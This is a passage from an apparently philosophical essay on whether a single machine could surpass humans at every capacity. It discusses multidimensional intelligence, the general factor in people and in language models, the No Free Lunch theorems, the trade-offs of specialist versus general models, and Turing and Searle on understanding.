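McGinn and Chomsky's view is more favourable to machines than Deutsch's, because if the human brain's built-in biases close it off from some theories, a machine with different biases might understand them. On Deutsch's view, people and machines would tie on what they could understand given unlimited time, just as they do at noughts and crosses. That would count against the class claim only if understanding given unlimited time were treated as a capacity, and nobody has ever exercised it. A universal explainer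 could in principle learn an explanation that took ten thousand years, but no actual person would live long enough to do so.

The matter would be hard to settle by experiment. If a machine kept making correct predictions from a theory that no physicist could follow, McGinn could say that human minds were incapable of understanding it, while Deutsch could say that the physicists needed more time.

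## Whether intelligence can be ranked on one scale

Kelly thinks the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless because it treats intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, with small animals low on the scale, geniuses high, and future machines possibly higher still. Kelly argues that intelligence is a mixture of many kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial logic and long-term memory, and that minds combine them in different amounts.

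Kelly's evidence comes mostly from animals. If intelligence were one quantity, he writes, scientists could rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla, but they have no measure for doing so. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person, although it is less intelligent in other ways. Kelly compares the ranking to the old picture of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top, which is mistaken because every living species, including bacteria, has the same three billion years of successful reproduction behind it.

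### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject what they call the linear model, on which every intelligent being has at least a rough place on one line from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. Graphs of an intelligence explosion rely on this model because their vertical axis treats intelligence as a single quantity.

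The standard for "human-level" intelligence keeps changing. People regarded chess as a pinnacle of intellect until machines mastered it, and then stopped counting it. The standard is also vague, because nobody knows how to weigh strengths against weaknesses. A researcher could score a system on many types of task and combine the scores into a single number, but another researcher could choose different, equally plausible weights and get a very different number. And the standard favours whatever humans happen to be good at. People learn languages easily but struggle with abstract logic, and they cannot detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

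Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that a single number for intelligence measures anything real. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they call it more general when it covers a wider range of both. There are a great many goals and environments, and there is no correct way to count or weight them.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, sometimes within the same domain. For example, researchers can alter a picture so slightly that nobody sees the change, yet an image classifier will give it an absurd label. Some critics take this as proof that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. In their view, neither one silly mistake nor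 a high score on an IQ test reveals much about a system's other abilities.

They also predict that people will probably keep outperforming machines at some things for as long as AI's architecture differs from the brain's. If that is right, no machine with a different architecture is likely to satisfy the single-machine claim. But the argument against a single scale isn't enough to support this prediction, because a different architecture is a reason to expect different weaknesses but doesn't show that they will be permanent. Chess programs used to play badly in blocked positions, where long-term plans matter more than calculation, and later programs overcame this without coming to think like grandmasters. In Go, however, a strong amateur repeatedly beat a superhuman program in 2023 with a trick that another program had found.

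### Better at everything without a common scale

Ed Felten, writing for Princeton CITP, leaves open whether intelligence has many dimensions, but says Kelly is wrong that this would make "smarter than humans" meaningless. In Felten's baseball example, the professional is better at every skill, so we can call him the better player without deciding how much throwing matters compared with hitting.

The general term for this is dominance. One system dominates another when it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. The invented scores below show how dominance differs from having a higher total.

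| | Arithmetic | Persuasion | Recognising faces | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best humans | 3 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Machine A | 10 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Machine B | 5 | 7 | 9 | 7 |

Machine A is a strange intelligence. It beats the best humans by 30 points to 23 if all four capacities count equally, but loses by 39 to 38 if recognising faces counts three times as much as the others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel complain that such weightings are arbitrary. The ranking of the two machines also depends on the weights, since A beats B by 30 to 28 with equal weights but loses by 37 to 34 if recognising faces counts double.

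Machine B is ahead in every column, so it beats the humans whatever the weights, as long as none is negative and they are not all zero. The comparison only requires knowing who is better at each ability, so a point for arithmetic need not be worth the same as a point for persuasion. The single-machine claim is that something like Machine B is possible, so it makes sense even if Kelly is right that intelligence has no single scale.

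Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is stricter because it requires a machine to exceed people "greatly", and the size of a lead is hard to measure even for one capacity. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, notes that someone who scores six out of ten on a mathematics test is not 50 per cent better at mathematics than someone who scores four. Ratings like those in chess express a lead as a chance of winning, but they measure only success against other players.

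Dominance also depends on which capacities are on the list. A machine might be more persuasive than people on average but worse at persuading toddlers. It would then lead if persuasion counts as one capacity, but not if persuading each audience counts as a separate one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that no list is the correct one. The finer the list, the harder it is for any machine to lead on all of it, and a list fine enough to include noughts and crosses makes it impossible. The single-machine claim is therefore definite only once someone has fixed a list, and interesting only if the capacities on that list are broad enough to matter.

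### The chance of leading at twenty capacities

Having many dimensions does make it harder to lead on all of them. Suppose that there are 20 capacities and that a machine has a 90 per cent chance of exceeding humans at each. If the chances are independent, its chance of exceeding humans at all 20 is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12,

or about 12 per cent. With 100 capacities it would be about 1 in 38,000. To have an even chance of leading at all 20, the machine would need a chance of nearly 97 per cent at each.

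Correlation between the capacities changes the machine's chance of leading at all 20. If one common cause decided every case, so that the machine led at either all of them or none, the chance would be 90 per cent. If a single common cause and full independence were equally likely, the chance would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.12, or about 51 per cent.

Correlation between capacities can also make a machine less likely to surpass people at all of them. If every possible machine fell short of humans at exactly two of 20 capacities, with every pair equally common, then 90 per cent of machines would beat people at any given capacity, but none would beat them at every capacity.

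The meaning of the 12 per cent depends on what the 90 per cent measures. If it describes the variety among possible machines, then about one machine in eight surpasses people at all 20 capacities, and the single-machine claim is true because it needs only one. If it expresses doubt about whether any machine could ever surpass people at a given capacity, building more machines does not improve the odds. Someone who is 90 per cent sure about each of the 20 capacities, and whose doubts are independent, should be only 12 per cent sure even of the class claim. Such doubts are unlikely to be independent, however. Someone who thinks that the brain relies on physics that no computer can reproduce, for example, has the same reason to doubt many capacities at once.

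### The general factor in people

People's mental abilities tend to be positively correlated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in many populations and with many kinds of test. Spearman explained the pattern by proposing a general factor, g, that contributes to every score.

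Factor analysis is the method for finding such a factor. Suppose that everyone's score on a test is the sum of two parts, one due to g and one peculiar to that test. Each test has a loading, λ, which is the correlation between its scores and g. If g is all that the tests have in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings:

r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂.

Suppose vocabulary correlates 0.56 with arithmetic and 0.48 with puzzles, and arithmetic correlates 0.42 with puzzles. Then the square of vocabulary's loading is

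λ₁² = r₁₂r₁₃ / r₂₃ = 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64,

so the loading is 0.8. The other two loadings come out as 0.7 and 0.6. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance (a measure of how much people's scores differ) that g accounts for. Here the shares are 64, 49 and 36 per cent, an average of about 50.

A single general factor, g, can nearly always be made to fit the correlations among three tests, so checking it takes a fourth. If the first three tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and a memory test has a loading of 0.5, the memory test's correlations with them should be 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. If the actual correlations are very different, one factor is not enough. In people, g typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in test scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites a study in which the general factors from separately designed sets of tests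 correlated above 0.95.

However, some pairs of tests, such as two tests of knowledge, tend to correlate more strongly with each other than g alone predicts. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model therefore arranges abilities in three layers, with g at the top, broad abilities such as short-term memory and processing speed in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom. *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* describes a version with nine broad abilities and more than 100 narrow ones.

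The psychologist Howard Gardner proposed a more radical division in 1983. His theory of multiple intelligences now lists eight, including linguistic, musical, interpersonal and bodily-kinaesthetic intelligence. The theory is popular with teachers, but Waterhouse (2023), in *Why multiple intelligences theory is a neuromyth*, counts it among widely believed but unscientific claims about the brain. According to *"Neuromyths" and Multiple Intelligences (MI) Theory*, Gardner has admitted to making no significant effort to create tests for his intelligences, so it is hard to check whether they vary independently. *Multiple Intelligences in Teaching and Education* defends him by matching more than 500 studies of brain function to the eight intelligences. But abilities that use different parts of the brain can still correlate, just as people with strong arms tend to have strong legs. Chilson and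 Schwitzgebel cite Gardner for the view that human skills correlate poorly, but his theory is one of the weaker parts of the case against a single scale.

The positive correlations do not show that g is an ability. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson offered another explanation. If the mind has 100 small, independent abilities and each test draws on a random 50 of them, any two tests will share about 25, which gives a correlation of about 25/50 = 0.5. Factor analysis would then find a general factor that accounts for about half the variance, although no general ability exists. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical regularity, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes it. The evidence for psychometric g is very strong, but the existence of psychological g is still disputed.

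Kelly could accept everything psychologists know about g, because it describes how people differ from one another. A squirrel with a superb memory for acorns and no vocabulary does not fit that human pattern, and machines need not fit it either.

### A general factor among AI models

Researchers have looked for a general factor in AI by analysing models' scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, as if they were people's exam scores. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 LLMs on 27 tasks and found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used many more models and found one general factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance in 12 tests. They think it may reflect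 achievement (acquired knowledge) rather than intelligence.

Newer studies attribute even more of the variance in scores to a single factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, used a closely related method on 96 versions of leading models and found that one component explained 79 per cent of the variance in 12 benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83 models in six creative domains and found that one factor explained 81.5 per cent of the variance. This factor persisted after the researchers removed the effect of general reasoning ability.

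All these figures are above the human range, but much of the agreement between tests comes from how developers produce models. Krakauer points out that old models are bad at everything and new ones are good at everything. Giving the same tests to children aged 5 to 15 would likewise produce an enormous general factor, because the older children would do better at every test. The models also learn from much the same text, and their developers try to raise scores on the same well-known benchmarks.

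When Krakauer corrected for release date in 19 models tested on five benchmarks, the general factor's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. A similar correction by Zhu reduced the first factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but the estimates are so uncertain that the real drop could be zero. Even after these corrections, models of the same age that do well on one test tend to do well on others.

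Models show some signs of specialisation. Krakauer found that one component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent among four later ones, after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research group Epoch AI found a weak second component that it named after Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at long tasks with software but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics.

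Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the general factor in AI. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability affects how well models do at unrelated tasks, so increasing it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but improve together because customers want all of them and developers work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI considers Claude's uneven profile slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

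A machine could surpass people at everything even if AI abilities improve together only because developers work on many of them at once. In that case, though, there would be no reason to expect it to improve at capacities that no developer works on, such as comforting a frightened child. Benchmarks are little help in measuring these capacities because they mostly test what developers already care about. A general factor calculated only from AI models' scores ranks only those models, and people may have quite different strengths.

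### A faster Einstein

The psychologist Steven Pinker defends g as a measure of differences between people but thinks it has nothing to do with AI. In a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published as Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), he compares g to horsepower, which is a meaningful figure for a car but does not explain how the car moves. He thinks there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that AI will therefore produce "better and better gadgets" rather than a superintelligence.

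Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence and instead gave the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson then added equally fast versions of the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan and the novelist Jane Austen. He thought that most people would call such a group superintelligent, and that simulating their brains would be one way to build it.

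Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". He gave the example of politics, where Einstein thought that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. A machine that offered such advice in seconds would not, in Pinker's view, be superintelligent. Pinker also argued that speed hardly helps in searching an exponentially large number of possible theories. Aaronson answered that the simulated Einstein would already have the real one's talent for finding shortcuts in that search, before anyone sped it up.

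Pinker is right that a fast Einstein would not surpass people in every respect, since it would write no better novels than Einstein could. The group of simulated people comes much closer. If it included a simulation of the best person at each capacity, and each task went to the right member, it would match the best humans at everything and work faster. Its work would be better only where extra time to think and revise improved it. Such a machine would be formidable whether or not intelligence can be ranked on one scale.

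A second round of the debate, in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, was about whether superintelligence is a coherent idea. Pinker compared it to the word "superpower". Anyone can define a superpower as flight, X-ray vision and super-speed, and would recognise Superman on meeting him, but no single advanced physiology produces all these powers. People have built machines that fly and machines that see X-rays, each using its own technology. He added that simple programs had outdone people at parts of IQ tests, such as recalling strings of digits, since the 1970s, but that this hadn't helped anyone cure cancer.

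Aaronson replied that an idea is coherent if people would recognise an example of it, whether or not anyone can build one. He imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic hearing about a device for playing music, talking to friends, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic could reasonably have asked what these tasks had to do with one another. They have little in common except that a universal computer can do them all. That was enough to put them in one machine, although programmers still had to write separate software for most of them.

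Pinker also asked why anyone would want to duplicate an entire human when a good driving system or a good translator would be more useful. His question is a reason to doubt that people will build such a machine, but not to doubt that they could.

### Chalmers's version without intelligence

Chalmers's main argument for superintelligence assumes that intelligence is something systems can have more or less of. Later in the same 2010 paper he restates it for readers who doubt this, using only particular capacities:

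1. Some capacity, G, is self-amplifying. This means that any increase in it brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G.
2. People can create systems with more G than they have themselves.
3. Some other capacity that people care about, H, depends on G in such a way that a large enough increase in G always brings an increase in H.
4. So, absent defeaters, both G and H will rise far above the human level.

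Programming ability is one candidate for G. Suppose people build a system with 1.1 times their own programming ability. If the first premise holds, that system can build one at least 1.1 times as good as itself, and so on. After n generations, ability is at least 1.1ⁿ times the human level, or more than 100 times by the 49th generation. If the gains shrink from one generation to the next, the premise is false. The argument still needs a sensible scale for G, since measuring programming ability differently could turn proportionate gains into shrinking ones, but it does not need a scale for intelligence as a whole.

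H could be an ability to reason about some subject. Chalmers's exact condition is that for every level of H, there is some level of G above which a system always has at least that much H. To surpass people, a system needs only enough G for its H to exceed the best human's. If there are 20 such capacities, each has its own threshold of G, and a system above the highest threshold surpasses people at all 20. So if the third premise is true of every capacity, in the same kind of system, the single-machine claim follows.

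That is a strong assumption. Chalmers regards it as an open question how far capacities correlate in artificial systems, and he expects that a measure of intelligence might correlate well with calculation and less well with wisdom. He therefore suggests the weaker premise that more G makes a system better at creating other systems with H, even if it doesn't give the system itself more H. For example, a brilliant programmer with no tact might still write a tactful program.

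It is easier to believe that a tactless programmer could write one program that was better than people at tact, another that was better at recognising faces, and so on for every other human ability. That would be enough to show that machines as a class can surpass people in every respect, but showing that a single machine can do so requires one program that is better than people at all of these things.

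## Whether one system can be best at everything

Kelly's trade-off objection is that a system built to do everything will not be the best at anything. On this view, a machine that divided its memory and training among proving theorems, planning journeys and comforting children would do each worse than a specialist in that task.

If that is right, the general machine loses to other machines, but the single-machine claim compares it with people. A decathlete loses to specialist sprinters and jumpers but still beats almost everybody else at sprinting and jumping. The objection threatens the single-machine claim only if generality weakens a machine so much that it falls behind the best human at something.

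### The No Free Lunch theorems

The best-known mathematical support for the objection comes from Wolpert and Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). The theorems concern search methods that try points one at a time and use the values found so far to choose the next one.

For example, three boxes stand in a row, and each is either empty (0) or holds a coin (1), so there are eight possible arrangements. A searcher may open two boxes and succeeds by finding at least one coin. Two searchers, Near and Far, both open the left box first. Near then opens the middle box, and Far opens the right one.

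| Arrangement | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Far | fails | succeeds | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

Both methods succeed in six of the eight arrangements. Far's loss at 010 offsets its win at 001. Every other method does equally well, because any two boxes are both empty in exactly two arrangements.

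Wolpert and Macready proved that this happens in general. For any two methods a₁ and a₂,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where each sum runs over every possible problem f, m is the number of places tried, and d is the sequence of values found. Averaged over all problems, a clever method therefore does no better than a random one.

The average gives every possible problem the same weight. Suppose instead that no row alternates at every step, which rules out 010 and 101. Far now succeeds in five of the six remaining arrangements and Near in four. Far does at least as well as Near in each of the six, because the only arrangement where it does worse has been ruled out. In the same way, a machine could beat people at every task they actually do and do worse only on problems nobody has. Wolpert and Macready wrote that the problems people face in practice certainly do not all have equal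 probability. They also noted that one method might beat another by a wide margin on a few problems and lose by a little on many others.

They warned, however, that a method does well on real problems only if it suits their particular structure, not just because they have some structure. Averaged over all possible kinds of structure, the methods again perform equally well. A general learner therefore needs its tasks to have something in common.

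Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real tasks have simplicity in common. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A short program can print a million digits of pi, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be much shorter than the list itself. At most one bit string in 512 can be shortened by 10 bits, and at most one in 2⁹⁹ by 100 bits. Nearly all the problems that the No Free Lunch theorem averages over therefore have no pattern, and no learner can do well on them.

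Real data compress far better than that. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of figures, such as airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks learned to predict the right answers even though the tables had no spatial layout to exploit. Poggio (2026) points out in *A Perspective* that any function a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into steps with only a few inputs each, and that deep networks can take advantage of this. Together, these results make it less surprising that the same kind of network can learn chess, French and protein shapes, but neither shows that one network will be excellent at everything.

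### LeCun, Hassabis and the optic nerve

In December 2025, two leading AI researchers argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only seem general to themselves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

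LeCun supported his view with a count. The optic nerve from one eye has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, a yes-or-no visual task, such as spotting a cat, assigns a "yes" or a "no" to every pattern of fibres. Two fibres have four patterns, which allows 2⁴ = 16 different tasks, and three fibres allow 2⁸ = 256. A million fibres have 2^1,000,000 patterns and so allow

2^(2^1,000,000)

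tasks. A brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, at a generous 32 bits each, holds 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits. It can therefore represent at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) of these tasks. Since 2^1,000,000 is about 10^301,030, that is almost none of them.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies to every finite machine. A brain with 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits has enough states to represent every yes-or-no task on 51 fibres, but not on 52. A computer with a million times as much memory could represent every task on only 71 fibres. People and machines both fail at practically all of these tasks, most of which are arbitrary lists of answers that nobody would want to learn. The count therefore cannot be used to predict whether people or machines will do better at the rest.

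LeCun had also used the optic nerve in an earlier interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, to show how specialised the brain is. He imagined cutting a baby's optic nerve and reconnecting the fibres in a random order. The child would never learn to see as well as other people, he said, because neurons in the visual cortex mostly connect to their neighbours and rely on neighbouring signals coming from neighbouring points in the scene. A program need not share this limit, because it could record which fibres tend to be active together and use that to put them back in order.

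Hassabis thought LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universally intelligent system would act well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis called a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thought brains and large AI models came close to this. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from.

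LeCun and Hassabis therefore disagree less about what brains can do than about whether to call it "general". The single-machine claim concerns performance in the time available, so what a brain could learn with unlimited time matters little to it. People lose at chess by that measure, and LeCun says they lack the memory to explore enough lines of play. Hassabis answered that it was amazing that people had invented chess at all. Inventing good games is also a human capacity, so a machine would have to beat people at that as well as at playing.

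The LessWrong post *yann lecun on agi and ai safety* quotes LeCun as saying that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent".

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth co-author propose an alternative to general intelligence. They suggest that researchers aim for a system "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" that can also learn useful tasks people cannot do. They would measure progress by how quickly the system learns a new task.

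They reject generality as a goal, citing the No Free Lunch theorems and arguing that a system with finite energy can devote almost none of it to each of infinitely many tasks. They also cite negative transfer, in which training on one task makes a network worse at another because the two compete for its capacity or require opposing changes to its weights. Their favourite example of specialisation is AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins because its developers designed and trained it for that task. They think it highly unlikely that an AI built both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry would beat a specialist at either.

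The argument about energy works only for an infinite list of tasks, and people do a finite number of things. A human brain uses 20 watts for all of them. A 100-megawatt data centre could devote 20 watts to each of five million tasks. Chips may achieve less than a brain does with the same power, but the owner can buy more of them.

A system that can learn to beat people at any task might be unable to beat them at every task at once. It might forget how to do laundry while learning about proteins, as people forget languages they no longer speak. But a program can save a copy of its weights after each lesson. If there were a thousand tasks and each copy took up a terabyte, a thousand terabytes would hold them all. If it could reliably load the right copy for each task, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence would come very close to satisfying the single-machine claim.

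Goldfeder and colleagues partly concede this. They allow that a generalist could match a protein specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for instance by sending each question to a separate part of the network. They also describe the brain as a system of systems. If a person with specialised brain regions counts as one mind, a program with specialised parts should presumably count as one machine.

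### What it costs to train one model on many tasks

In principle, a general model need not sacrifice performance on any task. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a theorem about a model's excess loss, which is how far its average penalty lies above the lowest achievable. If a general model has no excess loss on a mixture of tasks, it has none on any single task and so matches every specialist. This is because no task's excess can be negative, so the average can be zero only if they all are. Real models always have some excess, and a low average can then include a high excess on one task. An average excess of 0.1 over ten tasks could mean 0.1 on each, or 1.0 on one task and none on the others.

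Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, measured how much performance a model loses in practice when it covers several domains instead of one. They started with a single model that handles text and images and produced five specialists from it, one each for science and mathematics, questions about pictures, reading documents, finding things on a computer screen, and understanding physical scenes. They compared these with two models that each covered all five domains. The scores are out of 100.

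| | Science | Pictures | Documents | Screens | Physical scenes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The specialist in each domain | 72.9 | 66.4 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 56.0 | 70.9 |
| One model, trained on pooled data | 64.7 | 59.7 | 76.0 | 77.3 | 51.5 | 65.9 |
| One model, combined from the specialists | 71.0 | 64.9 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 57.1 | 69.8 |

The model trained on pooled data did worse than the specialist in every domain. The comparison somewhat favors the specialists, because each was also trained with reinforcement learning in its own domain, while the pooled model was trained only on worked examples.

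The other general model did much better. Chang and colleagues made it by averaging the changes that specialist training had made to the original weights. They then had the merged model answer questions from each domain and trained it to bring its next-token probabilities closer to those of the relevant specialist. Although the final model was no larger than any one specialist, it scored about one point below the five specialists on average and above them on physical scenes.

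The experiment also shows negative transfer, where training one skill harms another. The original model scored 51.3 on computer screens. Training in science and mathematics lowered this score to 15.9, while training on questions about pictures raised it to 60.4. How much training one skill harms another evidently depends on which skills they are and how the developers train them.

Other developers have had similar results. *SEAgent* (2025) describes a program that teaches itself to operate software. In the first attempt, one agent trained on several applications together did worse than separate specialists. A single model was then trained on the specialists' successful runs and practised on all the applications, and it outperformed the specialists. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a Chinese model that was likewise made by training separate experts in areas such as mathematics and coding, then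 combining them into a single model.

The evidence from robots is mixed. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) reports that 16 separate training runs took 2.9 times as many steps as training one control program on many tasks together, for similar gains. But *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that a collection of specialist programs completed 40.6 per cent of attempts at 100 tasks, while a single program trained on all 100 completed 27.2 per cent. Part of that difference came from picking the best saved version of each specialist and the best settings for running it, and the specialists and the single program did not have equal computing power.

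### Specialists and the next general model

Competitive programming allows a more direct comparison between specialised and general models. In 2024 OpenAI gave its o1 model extra training in programming and a hand-designed procedure for choosing among thousands of candidate answers. This raised its rating on the contest site CodeForces from 1673 to 2214. o3, a later general model without any such procedure, reached 2724. On the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, o3 scored 395.64 points and the specialised version of o1 scored 213. OpenAI reports in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) that o3 had learned useful techniques by itself, such as writing a slow but simple program to check the answers of a fast one.

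*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same pattern. Specialised training raised the single-attempt score of Nvidia's large Nemotron model on the 2025 Olympiad from 45.5 to 50.7 per cent. GLM 5.2, a general model from another developer, scored 66.0 per cent. Specialised training helped a small model much more, raising its score from 21.7 to 48.5 per cent, which was higher than the large model's score before specialised training.

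A specialist therefore usually beats the general model it came from, but a better general model can overtake it. Developers can then specialise the better model, so the best performer at a given task may well be a specialist at any given time. Ficek and colleagues built a system specifically for the 2026 Olympiad. In an unofficial run under the contestants' time limits, it scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. To surpass people at programming contests, a general model would have to beat the best human's score, but not the specialist's.

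### Choosing the right specialist

A system that keeps its specialists separate avoids negative transfer altogether, but it has to choose between them. If a task comes with examples to test them on, this is cheap. By a standard bound that Goldblum and colleagues use, picking the best of N programs on n test examples will make its error rate look better than it really is by at most

√((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

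except with probability δ. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this comes to 2.2 percentage points for a thousand programs and 2.9 for a million. Adding more specialists to the collection hardly makes the choice less reliable.

Everyday problems don't come with 10,000 test examples. Even the collection of robot specialists relied on its developers to decide in advance which program would handle which task. A system on its own would have to recognise what kind of problem it faced, and its mistakes would reduce its lead over people. If it chooses correctly with probability r, the right specialist succeeds with probability s and a wrong one with probability w, its overall success rate is

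rs + (1 − r)w.

Suppose the best human succeeds 80 per cent of the time and a wrong specialist succeeds 20 per cent of the time. If the right specialist succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the system beats the human if it chooses correctly in more than 80 per cent of cases. If the right specialist succeeds only 82 per cent of the time, the system must choose correctly in about 97 per cent of cases.

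The trade-off objection is therefore weak where machines can far outperform people. If a chess program rated 800 points above Carlsen lost 100 points by becoming more general, its expected score against him would still be more than 98 points per hundred games. The objection is much stronger where even the best possible specialist would be only slightly better than people, as may be true of forecasting elections. A small loss from shared training or a few wrong choices could then make the general system worse than people, and falling behind in one capacity would be enough to make the single-machine claim false.

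Tasks that draw on several abilities at once, such as negotiation, are less of a problem for the claim than they seem. A machine that specialises in negotiation has to be good with figures, moods and words, so it is already fairly general. If such a machine is possible, a larger system can include it. Recognising the kind of problem is also a human capacity, so if the class claim is true, some machine is better than people at that too and could choose which specialist to use. It would still make some mistakes, and whether the system would outperform people despite them depends on how far ahead of people its specialists are.

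## Capacities said to need a body, feelings or consciousness

A machine that surpassed people in every respect would need some abilities that hardly look like information processing. In 1950, Turing listed 16 things that people said no machine would ever do, including being kind or friendly, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, falling in love, making someone fall in love with it, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new. People rarely gave reasons for these claims. Turing suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and could each do only one job.

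The list mixes performances with experiences. Using words properly, learning from experience and making someone fall in love are performances, since other people can observe whether a machine manages them. Falling in love and enjoying strawberries are experiences. Humour and kindness involve both. Humour, for example, includes the performance of telling a good joke and the experience of finding it funny.

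Friendship depends partly on what the other party is. Turing thought it would be idiotic to try to make a machine enjoy strawberries, but that the inability mattered because it would make it harder for a person and a machine to be friends as two people are. Similarly, a former drinker can tell a support group what giving up was like. A machine could compose a more moving speech, but it would be false, as it would be from even the cleverest person who had never drunk. The machine lacks the experience of giving up drinking, which is not a mental ability.

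Turing thought many of these objections were really about consciousness. If someone explains how a machine could do something on the list, critics tend to reply that the method is mechanical and so doesn't count. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied that by this standard nobody could know that anyone else thinks, because they would have to be that person to be sure. Examiners find out whether students understand something by questioning them, and Turing imagined questioning a machine about its sonnet in the same way. Asked why it had not compared its subject to a winter's day, the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one.

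### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued that even perfect answers would not be enough. He was attacking "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things. Some programs of the time answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man storms out of a restaurant without paying because his hamburger is burnt, such a program could work out that he did not eat it. Searle asked what it would be like to do the computer's job:

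1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing.
2. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch by their shapes.
3. They give him a third batch, with rules for choosing which symbols to hand back.
4. Unknown to him, the first batch contains background information, the second is a story, the third is a set of questions, and the symbols he hands back are the answers.
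5. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's.
6. He still does not understand a word of Chinese.
7. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so running the program does not make it understand Chinese.

According to the systems reply, which Searle associated with Berkeley, he is only one part of a larger system that includes the rules and the paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, leave the room and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

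A defender can say that Searle's head would then contain two systems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. Searle considered this reply and said that the Chinese system would know only that one squiggle follows another, not that the story was about hamburgers. But the two sides disagree about whether that system understands the story, and Searle comes close to assuming that it can't, though he accused his opponents of assuming without argument that it must.

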